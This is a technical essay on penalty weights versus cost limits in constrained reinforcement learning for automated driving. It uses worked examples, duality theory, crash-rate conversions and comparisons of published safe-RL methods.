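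The disadvantage is that the reward again trades safety against speed, which the separate cost was supposed to avoid. In the 2026 version, a close approach scores 1.05 less than a safe decision, and a decision outside the speed band scores 0.6 less than one inside it. Two decisions at the right speed therefore offset one close approach, and the 15 points for merging and reaching the goal offset 14. If the safety term is strong enough, the policy stays well below the cost limit and the limit has no effect. A user who raised the limit to get more assertive driving would then notice no difference.

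It also makes results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues use average reward to measure traffic efficiency. They report that it changed only slightly when they varied the cost limit between 0.1 and 0.001, and conclude that an engineer can tune the limit without affecting the reward. But their reward adds safety, success and speed together. A stricter limit could lower the speed reward by slowing the car and raise the safety reward by a similar amount, leaving the total almost unchanged. Separate averages for the three terms would show whether this happened.

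A designer who wants safer driving than the limit requires should keep the safety term in the reward and report it separately. If the term is only there to help the program learn, potential-based shaping can do that without setting how much speed or comfort a given amount of safety is worth. The potential falls as the time to collision gets shorter, so the car loses reward when it closes in on another vehicle and regains it when it drops back.

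## A penalty weight compared with a cost limit

A designer who puts a safety term in the reward has to choose its size. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites twelve earlier works that subtract a hand-picked number for a collision. According to the review, standards such as ISO 26262 don't help with this choice, because none defines safety in a form that a designer could put into a reward. The hand-picked number is a penalty weight, w. The program looks for the policy with the highest R − wC, where R is the expected reward and C is the expected cost.

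Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, object that when rewards and penalties are added together, high rewards can make up for high penalties. They prefer a cost limit because a carmaker that weighs speed against crashes in one sum can't control how its best policy balances them. A small example with invented numbers shows how far the objection holds.

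### Three policies and one weight

Suppose a car has only three policies for a stretch of highway. The cost is the average number of times per trip that the car forces another driver to brake hard.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 100 | Score at w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow slower cars | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Overtake in large gaps | 14 | 0.02 | 13.8 | **12** | 8 |
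| Overtake aggressively | 16 | 0.10 | **15** | 6 | −14 |

Aggressive overtaking scores higher than overtaking in large gaps if 16 − 0.10w > 14 − 0.02w, or w < 25. Overtaking in large gaps scores higher than following if 14 − 0.02w > 10, or w < 200. The program therefore chooses aggressive overtaking at weights below 25, overtaking in large gaps at weights between 25 and 200, and following at weights above 200.

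Raising the penalty weight from 30 to 190 changes nothing, while raising it from 24 to 26 cuts the cost to a fifth. An engineer can't tell from the weight alone that 26 will lead to one forced brake in 50 trips. She has to train the policy and measure it.

All combinations of reward and cost with the same score lie on a straight line, and Carrara and colleagues object that the carmaker can't control where on the best line its policy ends up. In the example, this is true only at the two change points, such as w = 25, where aggressive overtaking and large gaps both score 13.5. At any other weight, the best line touches a single policy, so the weight determines the outcome, but the engineer can't tell from the weight what the outcome will be. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point and adds that finding suitable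 weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

### The same policies under a cost limit

Now suppose the engineer drops the weight and sets a cost limit of d = 0.05, or one forced brake in 20 trips. Aggressive overtaking exceeds the limit, and large gaps leave more than half of it unused. The best choice is to use both. If the car overtakes aggressively on a share p of its trips, its expected cost is 0.02(1 − p) + 0.10p, which reaches 0.05 at

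p = (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.10 − 0.02) = 0.375.

The expected reward is then 0.625 × 14 + 0.375 × 16 = 14.75. An equal mix of following and aggressive overtaking also reaches the cost limit, but its expected reward is only 13.

No weight produces this result reliably. The cost is 0.10 for weights below 25 and 0.02 or less for weights above 25. At exactly 25, large gaps, aggressive overtaking and every mixture of the two score equally.

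If we add a fourth policy, overtaking in medium gaps, with a reward of 14.5 and a cost of 0.05, it doesn't have the highest score at any penalty weight. It comes closest at w = 25, where it scores 13.25 and its two neighbours each score 13.5. Under the cost limit, its reward is also lower than the mixture's, which is 14.75. But if the engineer doesn't allow the car to choose between policies at random, overtaking in medium gaps becomes the best policy within the limit, and a program that relies on a penalty weight would never find it.

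### The multiplier as a price

The two formulations are closely related, and the link is the Lagrangian. Instead of forbidding a policy to exceed the limit, one can charge it λ for each unit of cost above the limit and credit it λ for each unit below:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy meets the limit, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the policy's reward. The highest value of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward available within the limit. This holds for every λ, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. For d = 0.05, the bounds look like this:

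| λ | Follow: 10 + 0.05λ | Large gaps: 14 + 0.03λ | Aggressive: 16 − 0.05λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 25 | 11.25 | 14.75 | 14.75 | 14.75 |
| 100 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 17 |

The lowest bound is 14.75, which equals the mixture's reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward, so it is zero here. If the engineer bars mixing, the best reward drops to 14.5 while the bound stays at 14.75, so the gap is 0.25.

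For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L amounts to using λ as a penalty weight. An engineer who chooses the penalty weight herself has to accept whatever cost results, whereas the constrained formulation lets her set the cost limit d, which then determines λ.

The price also measures how much reward a slightly looser limit would add. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 allows aggressive overtaking on half of all trips and raises the reward from 14.75 to 15. The gain is 0.25 for an extra 0.01 of cost, or 25 per unit.

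| Cost limit | Best choice | Reward | Price per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | half following, half large gaps | 12 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 62.5% large gaps, 37.5% aggressive | 14.75 | 25 |
| 0.15 | always aggressive | 16 | 0 |

If one point of reward represents one decision at full speed, a limit of 0.05 implies a penalty equal to 25 such decisions for each forced hard brake, and a limit of 0.01 implies a penalty equal to 200. An engineer who thinks 25 is far too low has a reason to reconsider the limit. A penalty of 0 means the limit has no effect on the policy.

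### When a weight and a limit agree

A policy chosen by a weight is always the best one for some limit, namely its own cost. Suppose policy A has the highest score at weight w, and policy B costs no more than A. Since R(B) − wC(B) ≤ R(A) − wC(A),

R(B) ≤ R(A) − w[C(A) − C(B)] ≤ R(A).

No policy that is at least as safe as A earns a higher reward. In the example, a penalty weight of 100 and a cost limit of 0.02 both select large gaps.

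Converting a limit into a weight is harder. Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition), and the program allows any policy, including those that choose actions at random.

The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later decisions discounted. A policy's total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some third policy, whose reward and cost lie on the straight line between those of the original two. A graph of the best reward against the cost limit therefore never dips below a straight line joining two of its points, so a matching penalty weight exists for every limit that some policy can stay strictly below. The medium-gap policy lies below the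 line between two other policies, so mixing those two gives more reward at the same cost.

A limit of zero fails Slater's condition if costs are never negative, because no policy can have a cost below the limit. This causes no problem in the three-policy example, where following is the best policy at any weight above 200. On a real road, though, progress may rise so steeply with the first small amount of risk that no finite penalty weight would keep the risk at zero.

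A zero gap means that the best values agree, but the policies may still differ. In a later paper, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) trace this difference to random choices, which only the constrained problem can require. Maximising the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP, so whenever the constrained optimum has to be random, other policies must tie with it at the right multiplier. A program that uses a weight of 25 may then return a policy that overtakes aggressively on every trip, with a safety cost of twice the limit.

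They give an example in which the problem is worse. A robot must spend at least one-third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Choosing between its two moves with equal probability solves the task. If a weighted sum gives either of the first two regions more weight than the third, the robot stays forever in the region with the highest weight. If it gives both of them less, the robot spends half its time in the third region, which leaves too little for the other two. If all three weights are equal, every policy gets the same score. The researchers conclude that a constrained formulation can specify tasks that no fixed weighting can.

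The result also changes slightly for neural networks, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy. Suppose rewards and costs per decision lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95, and in every state the network can match any desired action probabilities to within a total difference of 0.001. For the example, the theorem bounds the loss at (1 + 25) × 0.001/0.05 = 0.52, or about 3.5 per cent of the reward. At γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives no useful bound because it first tightens the cost limit by 0.1, which is more than the limit itself.

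Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the short route crosses an unsafe bridge that the program must avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly at each step. It grew as they made the policy's representation coarser, and with the coarsest one the program couldn't learn a successful route. They could state the 99 per cent requirement directly in the problem, whereas a suitable penalty weight would have depended on the length of the detour, since each step on the grid subtracted 1 point.

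*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works out an example in which the gap stays above zero. The designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and wants the policy to meet its limit even for the worst value in that range. On a highway, this could be the probability that another driver makes room. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The blending argument probably fails for a range of values because the policy that reproduces a given blend depends on the transition probabilities, so no single policy reproduces that blend across the whole range.

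### Multiplying the reward by 10

Suppose the engineer now measures progress in different units, which makes every reward ten times as large. The three original policies then earn 100, 140 and 160, but their costs and driving behavior don't change.

| | Original rewards | Rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at which the choice changes | 25 and 200 | 250 and 2,000 |
| Choice at w = 100 | large gaps, cost 0.02 | aggressive, cost 0.10 |
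| Choice at d = 0.05 | 37.5% aggressive, cost 0.05 | 37.5% aggressive, cost 0.05 |
| Multiplier at d = 0.05 | 25 | 250 |

With a fixed weight of 100, the change of units makes the car force five times as many drivers to brake hard. Under the limit, only the multiplier changes, because the constraint contains no rewards and the policies that satisfy it keep the same ranking.

An engineer can change the scale of the reward without noticing. Suppose the car makes two decisions per second instead of one, with the same reward for each, and she adjusts the discount factor so that the car still looks equally far ahead in seconds. Its total reward roughly doubles, but a forced brake still counts once. The choice now changes at weights of 50 and 400, so a weight of 40, which used to select large gaps, now selects aggressive overtaking.

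A limit is just as sensitive to the scale of the cost. If each forced brake counted as 10 instead of 1, a limit of 0.05 would allow only a quarter of trips with large gaps and require following on the rest, for a reward of 11. This scaling mistake is easier to spot, because the limit is a number of forced brakes and anyone can check how much one brake counts.

### Weights and limits in training

In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, Kamran (2024) trained cars to cross simulated intersections, using collision penalties of 0.10, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20. The only other reward was 1 for a successful crossing. Higher penalties made the cars safer but much slower, and even the highest did not eliminate collisions.

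These penalties differ by less than they seem to, because a car that crashes also loses the point for a successful crossing. Before discounting, a crash therefore reduces its total reward by 1.10 at the lowest penalty and 1.20 at the highest, an increase of 9 per cent. If that small a change produces visibly different driving, choosing a penalty by hand requires care. However, some policies had not fully converged by the end of training, so the comparison may overstate the effect.

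Kamran also argues that this sensitivity makes it hard to move a policy to denser traffic or less cooperative drivers without retraining it. A cost limit doesn't remove the need to retrain, because a policy meets it only in the traffic it was trained for. But the engineer can keep the same limit when retraining, whereas the same penalty weight may lead to a different cost.

The right weight can change during training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* points out that a collision penalty must be small enough for driving under the current policy to score higher than standing still, and that the penalty generally needs to grow as the driving improves. Suppose a half-trained policy gets a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.30, while a parked car gets 0 for both. With a weight of 100, the half-trained policy scores −22, so the car learns to stay parked. With a weight of 20, it scores 2, so the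 car learns to drive, but at the end of training the same weight leads to aggressive overtaking.

A strictly applied limit of 0.05 would also reject the half-trained policy. Algorithms that adjust the multiplier can avoid this by starting it low and raising it while the cost is above the limit.

Carrara and colleagues compared penalty weights with cost limits in highway-env, on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The reward was proportional to speed, and the cost was the share of the drive spent on the wrong side of the road. They trained ten policies with different penalty weights and one policy that takes its cost limit as an input, so a user can change the limit after training. The single policy achieved nearly as good a trade-off between speed and cost as the ten, controlled the expected cost better and varied less between training runs.

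When they set the limit to zero, the car still spent about 10 per cent of the drive on the wrong side, which they attributed to errors in estimating the cost. Gao and colleagues' robot cars also collided more often than their limit allowed. A limit therefore works better as a safety specification than as a guarantee about the trained policy. It does make the failure obvious, because the engineer can compare the measured cost with the limit. A penalty weight gives her no such target.

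### Dangerous trips within a safe average

A common objection to cost limits is that they apply to an average. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, write that CMDP methods bound only the expected cumulative cost and so provide only probabilistic safety guarantees. In the example, 10,000 trips under a limit of 0.05 would include about 500 forced brakes. About 375 of these would occur on the 3,750 aggressive trips, an average of 0.1 per trip, which is twice the limit.

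This is a fair criticism of the average limit, but it doesn't favour a penalty weight. A weight multiplies the same expected cost and sets no ceiling on it. At w = 20, the car would overtake aggressively on every trip and force other cars to brake about 1,000 times. Someone who can't accept dangerous trips within a safe average needs a limit on the worst cases or on individual decisions instead.

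*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* makes a related complaint, that a constraint on expected cost resembles reward shaping and ensures safety only once training has converged. The methods are similar in that, at any fixed multiplier, the program maximises a weighted reward. But with reward shaping the designer chooses the weight directly, whereas with a cost limit she chooses how much expected cost to accept, and the weight follows from that. Under either method, a program that is still learning can make dangerous choices.

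### Safety that earns nothing

Once a policy meets the cost limit, a CMDP does not reward further safety. Suppose one policy earns 14.75 at a cost of 0.05 and another earns 14.74 at a cost of 0.001. Under a limit of 0.05, the first ranks higher, although it forces fifty times as many drivers to brake. With a penalty weight above about 0.2, the second ranks higher. The best argument for using a weight is that it penalises every unit of risk.

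The difference matters most when outside conditions make driving safer or more dangerous. Suppose an engineer retrains the car after better sensors halve the safety cost of every policy, or after denser traffic doubles it.

| Cost of every policy | Limit 0.05 | Weight 30 | Weight 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | reward 16, cost 0.05 | reward 16, cost 0.05 | reward 14, cost 0.01 |
| As before | reward 14.75, cost 0.05 | reward 14, cost 0.02 | reward 14, cost 0.02 |
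| Doubled | reward 14.1, cost 0.05 | reward 14, cost 0.04 | reward 10, cost 0 |

Under the limit, other drivers get no benefit from the better sensors, because the car uses the whole improvement to overtake more aggressively. In denser traffic, the limit protects them and the car gives up some speed. The weights don't follow a single pattern. With a weight of 150, better sensors halve the number of forced brakes. With a weight of 30, they more than double it, because aggressive overtaking has become cheap enough to be worthwhile. (Governments face a similar choice between taxing pollution and capping it.)

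With a penalty weight, a large enough reward can also outweigh any safety cost. If aggressive overtaking earned 30 on a new road instead of 16, its score at a weight of 100 would rise to 20, above the 12 for large gaps, and the car would overtake aggressively at a cost of 0.10. A cost limit of 0.05 would still rule that out, however high the reward.

Carrara and colleagues include a small preference for safety in their definition of the best policy: among the policies that respect the cost limit, it has the highest reward, and any tie goes to the policy with the lowest cost. With a limit of 0.15, for example, this rule would prefer a policy with a reward of 16 and a cost of 0.10 to one with the same reward and a cost of 0.14. If the riskier policy earned 16.01, however, the rule would choose it instead, and exact ties are rare when a neural network estimates the rewards. The tie-break removes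 only risk that brings no extra reward, so it doesn't resolve the objection.

A stronger remedy is to keep a safety term in the reward, as the merging studies do, alongside the cost limit, and maximise R − wC subject to C ≤ d. In the example with d = 0.05, a weight below 25 changes nothing. A weight between 25 and 200 selects large gaps, with a cost of 0.02, and the limit then matters only if the weight is wrong. If somebody multiplied the rewards by 10, a weight of 100 alone would let the cost rise to 0.10, while the weight and limit together would hold it to 0.05.

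### Choosing a driving style at random

The best policy under the limit drives aggressively on three trips in eight, which some people will find unacceptable even though the average cost meets the limit. All passengers face the same expected cost of 0.05 before the driving style is picked at random, but afterwards some are in cars that are five times as likely as the others to force another driver to brake. If an aggressive trip ended in a crash, the company would have to explain that its software had chosen that style at random. Testing also gets harder, because a tester who took five trips would have about a one in ten chance of never seeing the aggressive style.

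In this case, giving up randomness lowers the reward by less than 2 per cent, since overtaking in medium gaps earns 14.5 instead of 14.75. The car then behaves the same way on every trip, which seems worth the loss on a public road. The technical drawback is that the duality gap is no longer zero, and a program that searches by adjusting a multiplier will miss the medium-gap policy.

The car doesn't have to pick one style for the whole trip, either. The result on finite problems mentioned earlier shows that, with a single limit, an optimal policy may need to randomise in only one state. Such a car would overtake in large gaps, refuse small ones and choose at random only at one size in between, so its trips would differ much less from one another.

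Gaps on a highway can also be any length. A fixed rule such as "overtake if the car behind is at least 45 metres away" involves no chance, and an engineer can adjust its safety cost gradually by changing the 45-metre threshold. The best of these rules would probably perform nearly as well as the best mixture.

Not every network can represent a mixture. Paternain and colleagues note that many of the networks in use output only the average of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its spread. If such a network controls the steering directly, it can't represent a policy of staying in the lane five times out of eight and moving over the other three. At best it can output a bell curve centred somewhere between the two actions, so the car would most likely drive along the lane marking.

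## Choosing the cost limit, and where it conflicts with the reward

An engineer who replaces a penalty weight with a cost limit still has to choose a number. If the cost counts only collisions, she can derive a limit per drive from the crash rate of human drivers. If it also counts close calls, the limit can't be calculated this way, and someone has to set it by judgement.

### From collisions per drive to crashes per mile

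A drive in the merging study by Li and colleagues lasts about 12 seconds. At 22 m/s, the midpoint of the vehicles' starting speeds, the car covers 264 metres (0.164 miles) in that time. A limit of 0.01 collisions per drive therefore allows 0.01/0.164 = 0.061 collisions per mile, or about one every 16 miles.

*Quick Facts 2024*, a summary of official US road statistics, gives 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in 2024. The National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, gives the distance driven that year as 3,294 billion miles. These figures give a rate for human drivers of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles.

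| Collisions per merge | Crashes per million miles | Distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 610,000 | 1.6 miles |
| 0.01 | 61,000 | 16 miles |
| 0.001 | 6,100 | 160 miles |
| 0.0000003 | 1.9 (US drivers, 2024) | 530,000 miles |

To match the human rate, the limit would have to be about three collisions in ten million merges, some 30,000 times stricter than 0.01.

The comparison is rough because the US figure leaves out crashes that weren't reported to police, while a simulator records every contact. Many crashes also involve two or more vehicles, so the average car is in a crash more often than once every 530,000 miles. Finally, the US figure covers all roads, and most driving is easier than merging into dense traffic. Even if merging were 100 times as dangerous per mile as average driving, the matching limit would be 0.00003, still more than 300 times stricter than 0.01.

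A regulator may care more about deaths than about crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which at 22 m/s (49 mph) is one death per 1.7 million hours of driving. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. An approval authority that preferred an hourly rate could make the same conversion. If, for illustration, it allowed one death per 10 million hours, a 12-second merge could cause 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths on average. With one death per 157 police-reported crashes, as in the US in 2024, the limit would be about five collisions per 100 million merges.

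Learning algorithms can't work with collision limits this small. Li and colleagues' program stores 100,000 decisions, which cover about 4,200 merges. At the human crash rate, only about one in 800 stores of that size would contain a crash. Testing whether the car met the limit would also be hard, because by the rule of thumb used earlier it would have to complete about 10 million merges without a collision, or some 32,000 hours of simulated driving. Limits such as 0.01 are therefore best read as settings for an algorithm in a difficult simulated task, not as proposals for public roads.

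### Why a limit on a mixed cost has no crash rate

The limit in the merging study applies to the composite cost described earlier. In the 2026 version of the method, a collision adds 2 to it, and each decision at which another car occupies the target lane adds 0.3. Without discounting, quite different policies can use up a limit of 0.06:

| Merges with a collision | Merges with one decision beside another car | Average cost | Distance between crashes |
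|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.06 | 5.5 miles |
| 1% | 13% | 0.06 | 16 miles |
| 0 | 20% | 0.06 | no crashes |

An engineer can work out only the maximum collision rate. If each collision adds at least 2 to the cost and no cost is negative, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 per cent of merges.

A regulator who wants to limit the crash rate could train a policy, count its collisions and divide by its average cost, but the ratio would hold only for that policy. In the dense-traffic tests described earlier, two policies had the same average cost of 0.02, but one had about four collisions in 400 drives and the other about one, though these samples are too small to establish that the two really differ. The regulator therefore needs a separate limit on collisions, and the limit on close calls can then help the program learn.

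### A limit calculated from the rider's preference

Li and colleagues set their limit with a fuzzy-logic rule, which turns loose categories such as "aggressive" into a number. The inputs are the rider's risk level, from 0 to 100 per cent, and a traffic density between 0.5 and 1. The output is a cost limit between 0 and 0.1. Nine rules connect them:

| Rider | High density | Medium density | Low density |
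|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | small | small | medium |
| Neutral | small | medium | large |
| Aggressive | medium | large | large |

An input can belong partly to two categories. In the study's example, the density is 0.57 and the risk level is 45 per cent. Between densities of 0.5 and 0.7, membership in "low" falls from 1 to 0 while membership in "medium" rises from 0 to 1. If both change linearly, a density of 0.57 is 0.65 low and 0.35 medium. The risk level is partly conservative and partly neutral.

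Each rule is as strong as the weaker of its two conditions. The rule for low density and a neutral rider gives a large limit, with a strength of 0.65. Two rules give a medium limit, and the stronger has a strength of 0.35. The rule for medium density and a conservative rider gives a small limit, with a strength of 0.25. The program cuts off the curve for each size of limit at its strength, overlays the three shapes and takes the centre of the combined area, which gives a limit of 0.0595.

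In the paper's text, an aggressive rider in low-density traffic gets a small cost limit, one of the strictest, but in its rule table the same rider gets a large one. The table is probably right, since in every other case the limit stays the same or grows as the rider becomes bolder or the road emptier. The worked example doesn't show which is correct, because its risk level of 45 per cent is not aggressive to any degree.

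A value of 0.0595 is also more precise than the method justifies. Li and colleagues drew the curves and chose the rules from their own judgement, so the third digit has no basis in crash data or surveys of riders. The risk level has no unit, so a rider who sets it to 45 per cent can't know how many close calls she is accepting.

Their own tests give little reason to choose a loose limit. They trained policies with limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and the average cost depended strongly on the limit. Large limits could make training unstable, and small ones slowed it down. The best results for both cost and reward came at 0.01, about a sixth of the limit in the worked example. In theory, a looser limit can't reduce the best available reward, because it still permits every policy that met the stricter one. The result therefore reflects the training more than the driving task, but in practice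 a rider who prefers aggressive driving might accept more risk without gaining any reward.

### Risk that other road users share

The rule lets a rider choose a level of risk that people in other cars also bear. In the three-policy example above, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the reward from 14.75 to 16 and doubles the number of drivers who have to brake hard. Only the rider benefits from the faster trip, and the drivers who brake have not agreed to the higher limit.

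Li and colleagues expect that matching the rider's preferences will improve public trust in automated cars. Human drivers also differ in how boldly they choose to drive, but they must stay within traffic law and are personally responsible for the result. A driver's choice also applies to only one car, whereas a company that ships "neutral" as the default chooses for every rider who never changes it.

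A public authority could reasonably set the highest permitted risk to others and let riders choose freely below it. Riders could then decide how many lane changes they will accept, or ask for a longer following distance than the minimum. A CMDP can express this with two limits, one fixed for all cars and one that the rider adjusts. Riders' choices below the fixed limit would still affect other people, however, because an extremely cautious car can hold up traffic, for example by stopping at the end of a ramp.

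EU rules place duties on the manufacturer, whoever chooses the cost limit. The regulation on fully automated vehicles, as amended in March 2026, requires the manufacturer to meet parts of its safety-management duties through arrangements with any organisation that helps to develop, make or deploy the driving system, including contracted suppliers where relevant (European Commission, 2026). These arrangements would presumably cover a supplier that provided the decision-making software and, with it, the cost limit.

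### Gaps too short for a safe merge

A strict limit can conflict with the task. Suppose all traffic is moving at 25 m/s, every car can brake equally hard and drivers take 1 second to react. The braking distances in the safe-distance formula then cancel, leaving a safe distance of 25 × 1 = 25 metres. To merge, the ego vehicle needs a gap of about 55 metres: 25 metres ahead, 25 metres behind and about 5 metres for its own length.

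Li and colleagues space their simulated cars by a fixed distance plus 0.5 to 1 second of travel at the rear car's speed. At 25 m/s, that travel is 12.5 to 25 metres. The paper doesn't give the fixed distance, so the table assumes 10 metres.

| Spacing of the traffic | Gap | Room ahead and behind after merging in the middle | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m + 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 8.75 m | 0.35 s |
| 10 m + 1 s | 35 m | 15 m | 0.6 s |
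| Needed for a safe merge | 55 m | 25 m | 1 s |

The fixed part would have to be at least 30 metres for even the widest of these gaps to be long enough. (As printed, the study's formula gives "high" density the longest gaps. But the algorithm without a constraint succeeded less often in high-density traffic than in low, so the description may be the wrong way round.)

Human drivers in such traffic merge anyway and then drop back. Suppose the ego vehicle does the same in a 35-metre gap and needs another 10 metres both ahead and behind. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the car ahead, and the car behind drives 1 m/s slower still, both gaps are long enough after 10 seconds. At two decisions per second, a cost of 1 for every decision made while a gap is too short adds up to about 20 for the merge, but the highest limit the fuzzy-logic rule can produce is 0.1.

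If every drive has to include a merge, no policy can meet the limit. If the car can instead wait on the ramp at no cost, the best policy within the limit merges in one drive out of 200 and waits in the rest. Li and colleagues discourage waiting by adding a cost when the car nears the end of the ramp without having merged. In this example, that would raise the cost of the only policies that could meet the limit.

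They avoid the conflict by using a much more lenient cost. A car in the target lane adds to the cost only when it is within 5 metres and travelling at nearly the same speed, so being in the middle of a 35-metre gap, 15 metres from each neighbour, adds nothing. Their full method had an average cost of 0.02 at all three densities. Choosing 5 metres or 25 metres affects how the car drives far more than choosing a "small" or a "large" limit.

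With a lenient cost, the reward pushes the car up to the limit. Suppose a merge into a 35-metre gap ends in a collision once in 1,000 drives, and a merge into a 22.5-metre gap once in 50. Taking the short gap saves waiting time, so it earns more reward. Under a limit of 0.01 collisions per drive, the best policy takes the short gap in

(0.01 − 0.001)/(0.02 − 0.001) = 47 per cent of drives.

The car then crashes exactly as often as the limit allows, so any underestimate of the risk puts it over the limit. The small robot cars described earlier also collided more often than their limit allowed. An engineer who needs a crash rate of 0.01 on the road should therefore train with a limit below 0.01.

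### Checking whether any policy can meet the limit

An engineer can test a limit before she trains the final policy. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, define V*(s) as the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s. A limit d is achievable only if

d ≥ average of V*(s₀) over the starting states s₀.

To estimate V*, the engineer removes the reward and trains a policy to minimise cost alone. If this policy averages a cost of 0.03 per drive, no policy can meet a limit of 0.01. She then has to loosen the limit, change the cost or keep the car out of that traffic.

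Brahmanage and Kumar illustrate the problem with a small simulation in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. Each move goes as intended only with a certain probability. When that probability was too low, no policy could meet the cost limit, and their linear program returned no solution.

An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier does not show as clearly that a limit is impossible. It increases the multiplier, which sets the weight on the cost, for as long as the cost is above the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing. Eventually the reward hardly affects the policy, and the car does whatever has the lowest cost, which may be to stand still. An engineer who saw only the resulting policy could easily mistake an impossible limit for a badly designed reward.

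The cost limit is more likely to be impossible to meet in dense traffic. The fuzzy-logic rule lowers the limit as traffic gets denser, which gives more protection when more people are nearby. But denser traffic makes cost harder to avoid. Without a constraint, the basic algorithm in the merging study averaged a cost of 0.10 in low-density traffic and 0.44 in high-density traffic. The lowest possible cost probably rises too, though not necessarily by as much, and a limit that keeps falling will drop below it at some density.

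### Evidence of over-cautious driving

Robotics researchers call it the "freezing robot" problem when a machine finds every available action too risky and stops moving. Li and colleagues mention it as the danger of very conservative decisions, but it hardly affected their own cars. Adding the cost limit lengthened the average merge in dense traffic from 11.6 to 12.1 seconds.

Brahmanage and Kumar's experiments show this more clearly. They compared their method with four others, all of which accept different cost limits. The programs learned only from fixed sets of recorded drives. Nine of the tasks used the MetaDrive driving simulator, with three levels of difficulty and three traffic densities. The table gives the averages over those nine tasks. Cost is shown as a multiple of the limit, so any value above 1 exceeds the limit.

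| Method | Reward | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| CDT | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | −0.06 | 0.07 |

CCAC used only 7 per cent of the permitted cost, but its reward was negative in all nine tasks. It would rank as the best of the five on cost alone.

Across 21 robot-control tasks, the same algorithm's average cost was more than three times the limit. It may therefore have failed to learn how risky its actions were, which made it too cautious in one setting and not cautious enough in another. Its results are thus weak evidence that cost limits in general produce overly cautious driving. LSPC failed in the opposite way, earning the highest reward but exceeding the cost limit by 24 per cent.

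A policy can also have a low cost without being cautious. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the methods on a navigation task built from recordings of real ships. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters, 0.11 compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships, but it never reached its destination. It avoided other vessels by speeding away from the usual routes, averaging 21 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s for the recorded ships.

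Researchers should therefore report how many drives reach the goal, and how quickly, alongside the safety cost. An engineer can also make progress a constraint, for example by requiring the car to merge in at least 95 per cent of drives. If no policy can satisfy both the safety limit and the progress limit, the problem has no solution, so the engineer can see that the limits conflict. Without the progress limit, the same conflict could produce a car that stays safe by waiting on the ramp.

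### Policies that take the limit as an input

Each limit considered so far requires its own training run. A company that offered riders ten risk levels would have to train and test ten policies, and would have to repeat the work if a regulator tightened the limit. A budgeted Markov decision process avoids this by training one policy for a range of limits. The policy takes the limit, called the budget, as an input along with the state. Carrara and colleagues credit the idea to Boutilier and Lu (2016), whose method required a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous states and to learning from recorded experience.

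At every decision, the policy chooses an action and a budget for the rest of the drive. With a current budget of 0.2, it might stay in its lane with probability 0.75 and keep a budget of 0.1, or overtake with probability 0.25 and keep a budget of 0.5. If neither action adds an immediate cost, and ignoring discounting, the average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the whole plan stays within the budget. The policy can therefore save its budget for situations in which it brings the most reward.

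Training needs examples of cautious driving as well as fast driving. A program that explores only for reward collects mostly risky drives and learns little about low budgets. Carrara and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze with a safe corridor and a riskier, more rewarding one. Ordinary exploration stayed mainly in the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets. Their own program draws a random budget at the start of each training drive, so its training covers the whole range of budgets.

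Their driving experiment used the two-lane road with oncoming traffic described above. Each drive lasted 15 seconds and included two to six other vehicles. The car had the same five commands as in the merging study. The cost was the share of the drive spent in the oncoming lane, so a budget of 0.2 allowed an average of 3 seconds there.

One trained policy drove in three recognisably different ways:

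| Budget | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | stays in its lane and drives slowly |
| 0.2 | sometimes overtakes, then quickly returns to its lane |
| 1 | moves to the oncoming lane at once and drives as fast as it can, swerving to avoid oncoming cars |

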